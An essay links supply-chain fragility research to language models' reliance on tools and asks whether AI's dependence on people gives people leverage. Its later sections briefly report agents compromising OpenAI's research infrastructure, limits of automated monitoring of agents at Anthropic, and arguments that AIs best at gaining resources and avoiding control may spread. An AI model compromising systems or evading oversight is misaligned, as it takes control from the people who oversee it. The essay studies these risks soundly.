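Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, modelled what happens when many firms depend on one another for specialised inputs. Each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. A supplier is able to produce with probability r, and the link to it works with probability x. A link might fail because of a late shipment or a misunderstanding about the order. If failures are independent, the probability that a firm can produce is:

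(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here xr is the chance that one supplier delivers, so (1 − xr)ⁿ is the chance that all n suppliers of an input fail. The firm needs at least one delivery of every input.

Suppose a firm needs ten inputs, its suppliers can always produce, and each supply link works 99% of the time. With one supplier per input, the firm can produce 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time. With two suppliers per input, the chance that both links for a given input fail is 1 in 10,000, and the firm can produce about 99.9% of the time.

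Those suppliers may also need ten specialised inputs each, and so may their own suppliers. With one supplier per input, the 90% falls to 33% after two layers of production and to about 1 in 70,000 after three. Two suppliers per input prevent this, but only if the links are reliable enough. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the following chances that a firm with ten inputs and two suppliers for each can produce:

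| Reliability of each link | 1 layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 97% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 60.1% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

In very long chains, the threshold is about 97.4%. Just below it, the share of firms that can produce drops from more than 97% to almost zero. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice and show that it occurs in long chains whenever firms need at least two inputs and have at least two possible suppliers for each.

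In the table, a chain with five layers is hardly affected at 97% reliability, and the collapse comes only after more than ten layers. Few products are likely to need ten specialised inputs at each of 16 stages, so a sudden collapse of a whole economy seems unlikely. More plausibly, a small decline in reliability does much more damage to complex products than to simple ones.

### Why firms might stay near the edge

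Elliott and colleagues modelled firms that each decide how much to spend on making their links more reliable, for example by visiting suppliers or finding additional ones. They found that firms can end up at the edge of the precipice even when they can foresee it and each makes a sensible choice.

One reason is that each firm ignores the benefit to its customers. Suppose spending $10,000 on more reliable links would save a firm $8,000 in expected losses and save its customers another $6,000. The group as a whole would gain $4,000, but the firm would lose $2,000.

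A firm also has less reason to invest when its suppliers are already reliable, because at least one of them will probably deliver anyway. In the model, profits are lower when more competitors can produce. Both effects lead firms to let their links weaken. As the links approach the threshold, suppliers fail more often and backups become more valuable, so firms stop cutting their spending.

The outcome depends on how profitable production is relative to the cost of maintaining links. If profits are high enough, firms invest enough to stay clear of the threshold, and if they are very low, nobody invests. Firms settle at the threshold under a range of conditions in between. A planner maximising total welfare would never stop there, because a little more investment would raise output enormously.

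A network on the edge of collapse can cope with separate accidents, such as a fire at one factory, but it is vulnerable to a small shock that weakens many links at once, such as tighter credit, a backlog in the commercial courts or an epidemic. Microbial helpers would multiply and restore the supply, but firms in the economic model cannot strengthen their links quickly enough to respond. The length of a real collapse would depend on how quickly firms could strengthen their links.

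### Evidence from disasters

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), Barrot and Sauvagnat examined 41 major natural disasters in the United States. They compared the sales of listed firms with and without a supplier in a disaster area, excluding pairs of firms headquartered within 300 miles of each other. When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with an average growth rate of about 10%.

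That is a large effect, because these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' production costs. The suppliers' own sales growth fell by roughly 4 percentage points, so a loss in proportion to their share of costs would have cut the customers' growth by only about 0.1 points.

Barrot and Sauvagnat then used three measures to separate suppliers of specialised inputs from the rest. The table gives the fall in customers' sales growth, in percentage points:

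| Measure of specialisation | Specialised supplier hit | Other supplier hit |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sells differentiated goods | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| High spending on research | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Many patents | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The effect did not appear when a disaster hit a firm that supplied the customer at another time but not then, so the disasters were probably not just reducing demand for the customers' products. Customers' sales did not rise above their usual level afterwards, so the lost sales were apparently never recovered. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar of sales their suppliers lost.

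These figures may not apply to every supplier, because the data come mostly from firms that sell more than a tenth of their output to one customer, and such close partners may be harder than average to replace. However, the results were similar in a second dataset without this restriction.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) found in *Supply Chain Disruptions* that the 2011 earthquake in Japan reduced sales growth even among firms with only indirect links to the affected area. Growth fell by 3.8 percentage points in firms whose suppliers were in the area and by 2.8 points in those firms' customers. It fell by 3.1 points in firms that sold to the area and by 2.1 points in their suppliers. Suppliers that rely on payment suffer when their customers do, whereas a helper organism can often live without its beneficiaries.

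The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year. In their model, it would have lowered growth by only 0.21 points if firms inside and outside the area had not traded with each other. The 0.21 figure depends on the model's assumptions about how easily firms can replace one input with another, but the falls in sales come from direct comparisons between firms.

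Governments can also cause shortages. In autumn 2025, carmakers ran short of basic chips because of a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The Dutch government gave itself power over the company's decisions, and within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory there, which finished many of the chips the company made in Europe. Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. Other firms make similar chips, but a carmaker usually has to test a replacement before using it.

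A second supplier helps little if the same event stops both. In the example with ten inputs, suppose a quarter of failures affect both suppliers of an input. Even if the suppliers themselves can always produce, the firm then cannot produce about 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% when failures are independent.

### The case for specialising

Specialisation can raise output even when one producer is better at everything. Suppose factory A can make six pumps or six valves an hour, and factory B can make two pumps or four valves. If each divides a ten-hour day equally between the two products, they make 40 pumps and 50 valves in total. If B makes only valves, and A spends seven hours on pumps and three on valves, they make 42 pumps and 58 valves.

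In a microbial model, Kallus and colleagues found that two cell types also grew faster together than either could alone if each was better at making one of two products. When one type was better at both, it reproduced faster and so drove the other to extinction. Factory B, by contrast, can stay in business by charging less for its valves, so trade can preserve producers that natural selection would eliminate.

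Trade can also protect a firm from local disasters. Suppose each of two regions has a 5% chance of a disaster that stops production there for a year. A firm that buys everything from one region has a 5% chance of losing its whole supply and having to stop production itself. Buying half from each region leaves the average loss unchanged. But if the disasters are independent, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25%, while the chance of losing half rises from zero to 9.5%.

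Bringing production home can therefore increase risk if it puts more factories in one place. Carvalho and colleagues also modelled an expected earthquake in Tokai, a region at the centre of Japanese manufacturing. They estimate a more than 10% chance over 30 years that it would reduce national growth by up to 2.17 percentage points, over four times their estimate for 2011.

A firm that owns its suppliers still faces this risk. According to Elliott and colleagues, two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998 shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, and the company's earnings fell by $2.83 billion. Similar losses can be expected when a disaster hits a division that makes a specialised part for its own firm, according to a VoxEU summary of Barrot and Sauvagnat's work.

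Keeping some production in-house can still be useful as a reserve. If the firm in the make-or-buy example made a tenth of its parts itself, it would give up at least $1,000 of its $10,000 saving, and probably more because small-scale production is less efficient. In return, it would keep people who know how to make the part and could train others in a shortage. But it would pay for this reserve even in years when it didn't need it.

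## Language models that rely on external tools

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Like an organism that relies on its neighbours for a function, a model can use an external tool or database for what it would otherwise have to do from its own parameters. This is called tool offloading. For example, a model that looks up birthplaces in a database doesn't need to store them.

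How closely a language model's reliance on an external tool resembles Black Queen loss depends on how much the model saves by using the tool and whether it could still answer without it.

### What it costs to store a fact

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, worked out how large a model must be to memorise a set of facts about people:

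P ≥ (N / b) × the sum, over all attributes a, of log₂(Vₐ)

P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits per parameter, N is the number of people, and Vₐ is the number of possible values for an attribute such as birthplace. The proof is a counting argument. The parameters have at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and the model needs a different one for every possible set of facts.

In their experiments, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. The formula gives about 31 bits per person, or 8 per fact. Language models seem to store about 2 bits per parameter in practice, so each fact should take at least four parameters. When the researchers trained small models from scratch, the models needed about eight parameters to memorise each fact.

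Other models learned to write a query to a database and copy the result into their answer. When there were fewer than about 1,000 facts, these models memorised them anyway and did badly on databases they had not seen before. With more facts, they learned to write a query for any name, and the number of parameters they needed levelled off. A database therefore saves more parameters when there are more facts. According to a line fitted to the results, memorising 50,000 facts takes about 410,000 parameters, while a model with a database needs hardly more than it does for 1,000.

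The facts were mostly random, which favours the database. When family members shared a birthplace, an address and an occupation, models needed fewer parameters to memorise the facts, because one pattern covered many of them. The main experiments also don't measure how well the models with a database would do without it.

*T1* (2025) shows that a model that checks sums from a memorised table must store information that grows with the cube of the largest number, and that a model with a checking tool need not store the table. But arithmetic follows rules, so a model can learn a method for adding instead of memorising a table, and the tool probably reduces storage by much less than this result suggests.

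Memorising facts also takes more training than learning to look them up. Houliston and colleagues found that existing models of up to 8 billion parameters needed fewer than 20 training steps to learn to query the database, however many facts it held. Memorising took longer as the number of facts grew, and it made the models worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. Learning to use the database hardly affected their scores.

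The comparison is less one-sided when the model is in use. A model that has memorised a fact can answer at once, while one with a database has to write a query and wait for the result. But a standard model uses all its parameters for every word it produces, including those that store facts irrelevant to the question. A smaller model with a database avoids this extra computation.

### Never learned, unused or erased

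A model that fails without its tool may have lost the ability to do the task during later training, which is the closest match to losing a gene. It may instead still have the ability but not use it, like a bacterium that has switched off a pathway. Or it may never have learned to do the task, just as algae never had the ability to make vitamin B12.

A language model can easily appear to lack an ability that it has but does not use. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested how well four models recalled facts without tools. By default, they recalled facts less well than they could, and further training improved their recall.

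To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare a model whose tool has been taken away with a similar model that trained without one. *Toolformer* (2023) set up such a comparison. The researchers had the language model GPT-J insert tool calls into ordinary text, and kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. They trained GPT-J on this text and tested it with the calls switched on and off. They also trained a second copy on similar text without any calls.

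RETRO, an earlier system, looks up passages similar to the text so far and uses them to predict what comes next. According to *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), it matched ordinary models with ten times as many parameters on some datasets. With retrieval switched off, it did about as well as an ordinary model of its own size, so it had gained a supplier without losing much of its own ability. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) later found that the gains came almost exclusively from copying retrieved text word for word. RETRO's results are therefore better evidence that models can need fewer parameters when text is stored externally than that they can do so when skills are.

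### Keeping facts out of the parameters

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, went further and trained models not to memorise facts in the first place. They did this in five steps:

1. GPT-4o, a large commercial model, marked the facts in 1,000 documents and added a database query before each one.
2. The researchers used a smaller model to remove badly formed or unsupported queries.
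3. Another model learned from the cleaned examples and marked up the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.
4. The new model then trained on the marked-up text. It learned to predict the queries and the surrounding words, but training ignored its predictions of the facts themselves, so it had little reason to memorise them.
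5. In use, the model writes a query whenever it needs a fact. The software finds the closest match in the database and inserts the answer, and the model carries on writing.

The researchers trained one 382-million-parameter model in this way and another of the same size on the same text without queries. FactScore measures the percentage of claims in biographies the model writes that a trusted source supports, and T-REx measures how often the model can fill in a fact missing from a statement.

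| | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained with the database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same model, database removed | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

With its database, the small model came close to LLaMA2-7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough, because LLaMA2-7B learned from a much wider range of text and the small model's parameter count leaves out the database. Houliston and colleagues measured eight parameters per fact. At that rate, memorising 54.6 million facts would take about 440 million parameters, more than the small model has in total. Real facts are more predictable than random ones, so the true number is probably lower.

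Without the database, the small model's FactScore was only slightly below that of the ordinary model, which had itself learned few of these facts. The small model's T-REx score was 13.5 points lower than the ordinary model's. It had never learned the missing facts, so it had not lost them. It did as well as the ordinary model on five tests of general language understanding, so the gap seems to be mostly in factual knowledge.

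These scores can be used in a calculation like the Black Queen condition, B > C. On T-REx, the model with the database scores 6.1 points higher than an ordinarily trained model when the database works and 13.5 points lower when it doesn't. It therefore does better on average if the database works at least 69% of the time. For biographies, the threshold is 6%. The calculation leaves out the extra computation needed to write queries during both training and use.

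However, a model may be able to benefit from an outside source without giving up its own knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also gave a standard model with 355 million parameters four relevant Wikipedia articles for each question. It scored 75.8 on T-REx, compared with 58.7 for a model of the same size trained with the database, but did worse on biographies (20.1 against 23.9). If articles are easy enough to supply, developers have less reason to keep facts out of a model.

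### Taking the calculator away

A model uses a calculator much as it uses a database. It writes an expression between two markers, the software works out the answer and inserts it, and the model continues. A tool that runs code works the same way, except that the model writes a short program.

In *Improving Tool Internalization for Small Models*, Maty Bohacek and Jason Zhang tested what happens when a model trains with a calculator and then has to work without it. The work was a student project at Stanford. Their model had half a billion parameters and had to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. It first learned to use the calculator from the solutions of a larger model. Copies of it then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, with or without the calculator. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

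| Training | Tested without calculator | Tested with calculator |
|---|---|---|
| No calculator during reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 48.4% |
| Calculator always available | 3.6% | 54.3% |
| Calculator gradually withdrawn | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| No calculator, and no earlier lessons from the larger model | 55.3% | 58.8% |

The model that always had the calculator failed almost completely without it. In about two-thirds of its attempts, it still wrote calculator calls, although they returned no results. Gradually withdrawing the calculator prevented this failure but also removed most of the advantage in tests with the calculator.

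Bohacek and Zhang interpret the collapse as a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, because the model could still solve the problems with a calculator. But success with a calculator shows that the model can choose which numbers to combine, not that it can still do the arithmetic. A better test would block calculator calls so that the model has to write out the working itself.

The last row of the table shows that the model without lessons from the larger model did slightly better without a calculator than the calculator-trained model did with one. Bohacek and Zhang think that the lessons overwrote some of the model's earlier skill, which would make this a case of erasure. The project trained only one model for each row and tested them on 50 problems, so small differences in the table mean little, but the fall to 3.6% is so large that the choice of problems can't explain it.

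Other studies found no such collapse:

- *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) divides each answer into segments, such as calling a tool and using its output, and gives each segment its own credit. On standard tests without tools, the trained models did as well as they had before the training.
- *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. Without the tool, they did about as well as models that had trained without it.
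- *AdaTIR* (2026) rewards models for avoiding unnecessary calls. Without tools, its model scored 4.8 percentage points higher than a comparison model on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.
- *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an image model that used its tool in about 20% of early attempts and later stopped. It still ended up 1.1 points ahead of a model that had never had the tool, though a gap that small could be chance.

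Training with tools therefore does not inevitably cause the collapse. The collapse may require a small model with a strong habit of calling the tool, and rewards that depend only on the final answer. Accuracy without the tool also depends on how researchers remove it. In the image study, describing a tool in the instructions but forbidding its use lowered accuracy by 5.8% in one model and 13.0% in another, compared with not mentioning the tool. Some of the apparent dependence in such tests may be confusion about a tool that seems to be available.

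### Calling tools without needing them

Many models call tools for questions they could answer without them. To measure this, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, had models attempt school-level mathematics problems eight times each without tools. They counted a problem as simple for a model if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts. The models then tried the problems again with optional tools.

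Six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged about one tool call for every two simple problems. With tools, their accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on these problems and rose from 16% to 46% on the harder ones. Regression to the mean probably explains part of both changes. The researchers sorted the problems by the models' scores without tools, so a problem was more likely to count as simple if a model had been lucky on it, and the model's score on that problem would tend to fall on a second try even without tools.

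Counting calls avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, averaged 2.2 calls on problems it almost always solved without tools, but often made none on problems it almost never solved. Its calls are therefore weak evidence of which abilities it lacks. *SMART* (2025) had already found that two agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), XAgent and AgentGPT, repeatedly called tools across 50 tasks that ideally needed none.

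Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the overuse to rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is right. Such rewards don't penalize unnecessary calls, and the number of calls rose during training. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 67% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 61% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy, so the models must have kept the ability to do without most of those calls.

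Telling a model to make fewer tool calls works less well. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such instructions also reduced calls on hard tasks where the model needed the tool.

### Agents that delegate to other models

An agent can also pass part of its work to another model, but there is much less evidence on whether this makes the agent lose abilities. *Factored Agents* (2025) split the work between one model that interprets the task and another that has memorised how to use particular tools. The specialised model helped more than GPT-4o did in the same role.

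The split is based on the idea that memorising tools weakens a model's ability to learn new tasks from its instructions. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters did as well on the chosen tests of this ability after learning the tools as before. Even a clear decline would have shown only that the two abilities compete for space in the model. To find out whether delegation causes a model to lose an ability, researchers would have to train one model with a partner and a similar model alone, then test both without a partner.

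### What takes the place of selection

A microbe that saves resources leaves more descendants. Models don't reproduce, but two processes have a similar effect. During training, parameter changes that bring higher rewards persist. Developers then decide which models to release, copy or abandon, based partly on how much each task costs.

A small model with a database could win this second contest even if the database sometimes fails. Suppose a company handles a million tasks a day, and each task costs three cents with a large model or one cent with a small model and a database. The small model saves $20,000 a day. If a day without the database would cost the company $500,000, the small model is the better choice as long as such days happen less than once every 25 days.

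Developers also influence how much a model depends on tools when they choose its training examples. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that filtering a set of training examples in one way taught a small model not to call tools, while filtering it in the opposite way taught the model not to decline requests. Researchers' advice to developers may also matter. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, a talk about the paper of the same name, Odonnat (2026) concludes that learning to use tools is better than memorising facts.

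Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, could spread dependence on tools. The small model may learn to call a tool from the larger one but not acquire the larger one's ability to do the task unaided. Something like this may have happened in Bohacek and Zhang's project, where the larger model used the calculator in about 47% of its solutions and the small model learned to use it from 5,000 examples.

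None of these studies shows a model losing an ability because the loss saves resources, as the Black Queen hypothesis would require. Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept facts out of their model. Bohacek and Zhang's model came to depend on its calculator because of its rewards, but this saved no resources, since the model had the same number of parameters whether or not it could do arithmetic. A bacterium that loses a pathway immediately needs fewer resources, whereas a model needs fewer only if its developers decide to make it smaller.

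Testing successive models without tools would give better evidence. The pattern would look much more like Black Queen loss if developers were choosing models for their low cost, and abilities that tools supply cheaply declined while others improved. A decline alone would not be enough, since developers might have stopped training an ability for other reasons.

### When several services share a supplier

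On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that routes and filters traffic for many websites, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude, which belong to competing companies. Cloudflare traced the fault to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file it used to detect automated traffic. The software that read the file could not handle the larger size. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

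The outage stopped people from reaching the two models without making either less capable, so it is evidence about the fragility of AI services rather than lost abilities. But a database or search engine that many models rely on could fail in the same way, and then switching between those models would not help.

Rare outages are unlikely to stop developers from offloading. Losing the database for three hours a year, about 0.03% of the time, would lower the yearly average T-REx score of Zhao and colleagues' model by less than 0.01 points. A developer who looks only at averages would barely notice, even if the outage came at a terrible time for some users.

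Developers can recover from the loss of a tool in ways that microbes can't. They can keep a copy of the database, and at 100 bytes per fact, 54.6 million facts would take only about 5.5 gigabytes. They can run a calculator on the same machine as the model. They can store an older model that works without the tool. A stored model uses almost no resources and doesn't compete with its successor, whereas a bacterial helper has to keep growing among the beneficiaries or disappear.

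Retraining can also restore some abilities. Bohacek and Zhang's gradual withdrawal took only 100 training steps, but they used it to prevent dependence and did not try it on a model that was already dependent. Retraining is much easier for arithmetic, which a model can practise, than for millions of facts it never learned.

These remedies work best for tools that developers can copy and run themselves. A developer can't easily copy a search engine that covers today's news, or another company's model. A model that keeps calling a missing calculator also won't switch to a fallback by itself, so the software around it has to detect the failure and hand the task to a model that can work without tools.

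## Whether AI dependence on people gives people leverage

AI systems depend on people as well as on tools. People now supply most or all of these:

- Chips, which come from some of the most expensive factories in the world
- Electricity, and the equipment that generates and carries it
- Maintenance, such as replacing failed parts in data centres
- Data, including published text and judgements about which answers are good
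- Research direction, meaning decisions about what to study, which results to trust and what to release
- Legal standing, because an AI system generally cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name

AI's dependence on people gives hope to those who worry that AI will push humanity aside. If AI systems and the companies that run them cannot operate without people, then people who object to what AI is doing would have leverage, because they could influence those systems and companies by refusing to cooperate.

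### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), a standard account of such power in sociology, equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants what A provides and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. An employee with three other job offers depends less on her boss than one with none, so the boss has less power over her. The weaker side can shift the balance by finding other sources or by forming a coalition.

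Four tests of leverage follow from this:

- Can the supplier withhold the product?
- Does the user have substitutes?
- How fast could the user acquire the function for itself?
- Can the suppliers act together?

To see how the tests combine, suppose a refusal costs the user $1 million a day, and replacing the supplier would take 60 days and cost $10 million. The user should then concede at most $70 million to end the refusal. A partial substitute that halves the daily loss lowers the limit to $40 million. If instead the user could replace the supplier in six days, the limit would be $16 million.

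These figures assume that every supplier refuses. Suppose instead that ten people could each supply everything the user needs, and each has a 90% chance of joining a boycott. All ten join only 35% of the time, and otherwise the user buys from someone who stayed out. With 100 people, the chance that all of them join is about 1 in 38,000.

### Indispensable but powerless

*Prochlorococcus* needs other microbes, such as *Alteromonas*, to remove peroxide, and it cannot quickly regain catalase. *Alteromonas* cannot use this dependence to change what *Prochlorococcus* does, because it cannot stop protecting its neighbours without exposing itself to peroxide, and its cells have no way to coordinate in withholding that protection. Its "job security" means only that selection preserves its ability to remove peroxide.

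Leverage doesn't require intelligence, though. Soybean plants feed the rhizobia in their roots, which supply nitrogen in return. In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) replaced the nitrogen gas around some of the bacteria with argon, so those bacteria had no nitrogen to convert. They reproduced about half as much as the others, possibly because the plant gave them less oxygen. What the plant gives the bacteria depends on what they do, whereas *Alteromonas* protects *Prochlorococcus* regardless of what the latter does.

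### Data that people have already released

Text on the public internet resembles a leaky function because people write it for their own purposes and AI developers can copy it. An author who stops publishing does not remove the copies that developers already have, so people can withhold only new text.

Some website owners are trying to withhold the text that AI developers depend on. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied the instructions that websites give to programs that collect text. Within a year, new restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and over 28% of its most actively maintained sources. But these instructions are only requests, and a program can ignore them.

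How much new human text matters depends on whether models can learn from other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on Wikipedia text and used its output to train the next. They repeated this over several generations, and the models got worse. They call this decline model collapse and argue that information about rare cases disappears first.

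A simple statistical example shows why. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the previous generation's distribution and uses their variance, a measure of spread, as the variance of its own distribution. If the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of samples, it is on average 1% lower than the previous generation's. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original, and values far from the average have become very unlikely.

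However, the language models deteriorated only slightly when each generation kept 10% of the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that developers have no reason to discard old data. In their simplest model, replacing the data every time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If developers add each generation's output to everything before it, the error after n generations is larger than the first by a factor of:

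1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65.

The dispute continued with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), in which Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), members of the same group found that selecting the best synthetic examples can prevent model collapse. A program can select the examples in mathematics or coding, where it can check answers, but people may still have to select them where quality is a matter of taste.

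The replies weaken the case that people can use human data as leverage, though they don't show that the data is worthless. A developer can reuse stored text indefinitely, whereas a cell uses up its store of amino acids. People have more leverage over data that developers haven't yet stored, such as news, private records and expert judgements, and when they can refuse together. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI in scripts.

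### Chips and signatures

Advanced chips come closest to passing all four tests. In 2025 the Dutch company ASML was the only firm selling the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government would not let it sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers had no equal substitute, and a sole supplier doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. But refusing to supply something gives the user a strong reason to learn to make it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, although it had not yet produced working chips.

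A few companies and governments have this leverage, but the average person has none. Those that have it mostly use it against other companies and governments.

Legal standing is almost the opposite case, because billions of people can supply it. A system that needs a signature or a bank account needs only one willing person, so everyone else's refusal achieves little. A legal loophole might remove that need too. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2015) argues that American law could allow software to control a company with no human members, though other lawyers dispute this. Governments could close such loopholes, but a single permissive country might keep one open.

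### Research direction

The best measurements are of AI research itself, and most come from the companies that do it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company rated its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none at AL5.

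Human supervision of AI agents can be limited. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts reached a person.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that people still set research priorities and decide whether to release a system, and that high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. Among the agents' successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, over half involved at least one human intervention, and the rest, nearly half, involved none. The tasks with interventions might still have succeeded without them, since an intervention can also speed up the work or change its aim.

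Agents are already replacing some human help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

More recently, METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and people remained in control. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check the findings, because Anthropic redacted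 most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's estimate of how much researchers gain from AI doesn't measure how much AI development needs them. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. Nobody has measured the pace without people, but it would probably be close to zero for now, because Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in any area it measured.

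### How long researchers will be hard to replace

The part of a job that people still do becomes more important as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose human review takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes the other 80% instantaneous. The project then runs only five times as fast, and any further speedup has to come from shortening the review. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

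A study of Anthropic's staff points the same way. Agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). But these delays may not harm the company much. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

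A bottleneck gives reviewers some leverage, but it also gives their employer a reason to automate the review. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. AI systems have improved quickly at some research skills. On a test of reproducing published results, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they went from about 20% success in 2024 to near the maximum score 15 months later. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes much further and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It may well not compound, because computing power or the remaining human tasks could slow progress. The benchmarks also mostly use tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing a research direction. Still, it would be unwise to count on researchers being irreplaceable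 for decades.

People at these companies can withhold their cooperation today. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on Astra, a new model that might have had dangerous hacking abilities. The restriction did what it was meant to do for Astra. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models made up for about 85% of the fall.

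If researchers at one company refused, the work could shift to its rivals in the same way. Researchers would have to act together across companies, and probably across countries, to prevent that.

Even if people keep control of research, very few of them may hold it. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, described by The Decoder, people continue to set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. AI's dependence on people might give those 100 enormous leverage, but it would give none to the thousands who would once have done the work.

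### Whether people can keep influence without being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work and its owners paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken. Losses of influence could also reinforce one another, since people with less income would find it harder to resist laws that favour AI's owners.

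Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial test of whether being needed gives people leverage, because their governments need less from their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built while governments need people can outlast that need, although an oil state still needs police, teachers and soldiers.

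Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet they vote and own property, and politicians compete for their support. But their rights depend on courts and government offices run by people who expect to retire too. It is less clear that such rights would survive if AI ran the courts and offices as well.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and armies that hand more work to AI may outcompete more cautious ones, and that the AI systems that spread could be those best at gaining resources and avoiding control. People choose which systems to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to breed, so they could select for obedience. But competition limits that choice if a less obedient system earns more.

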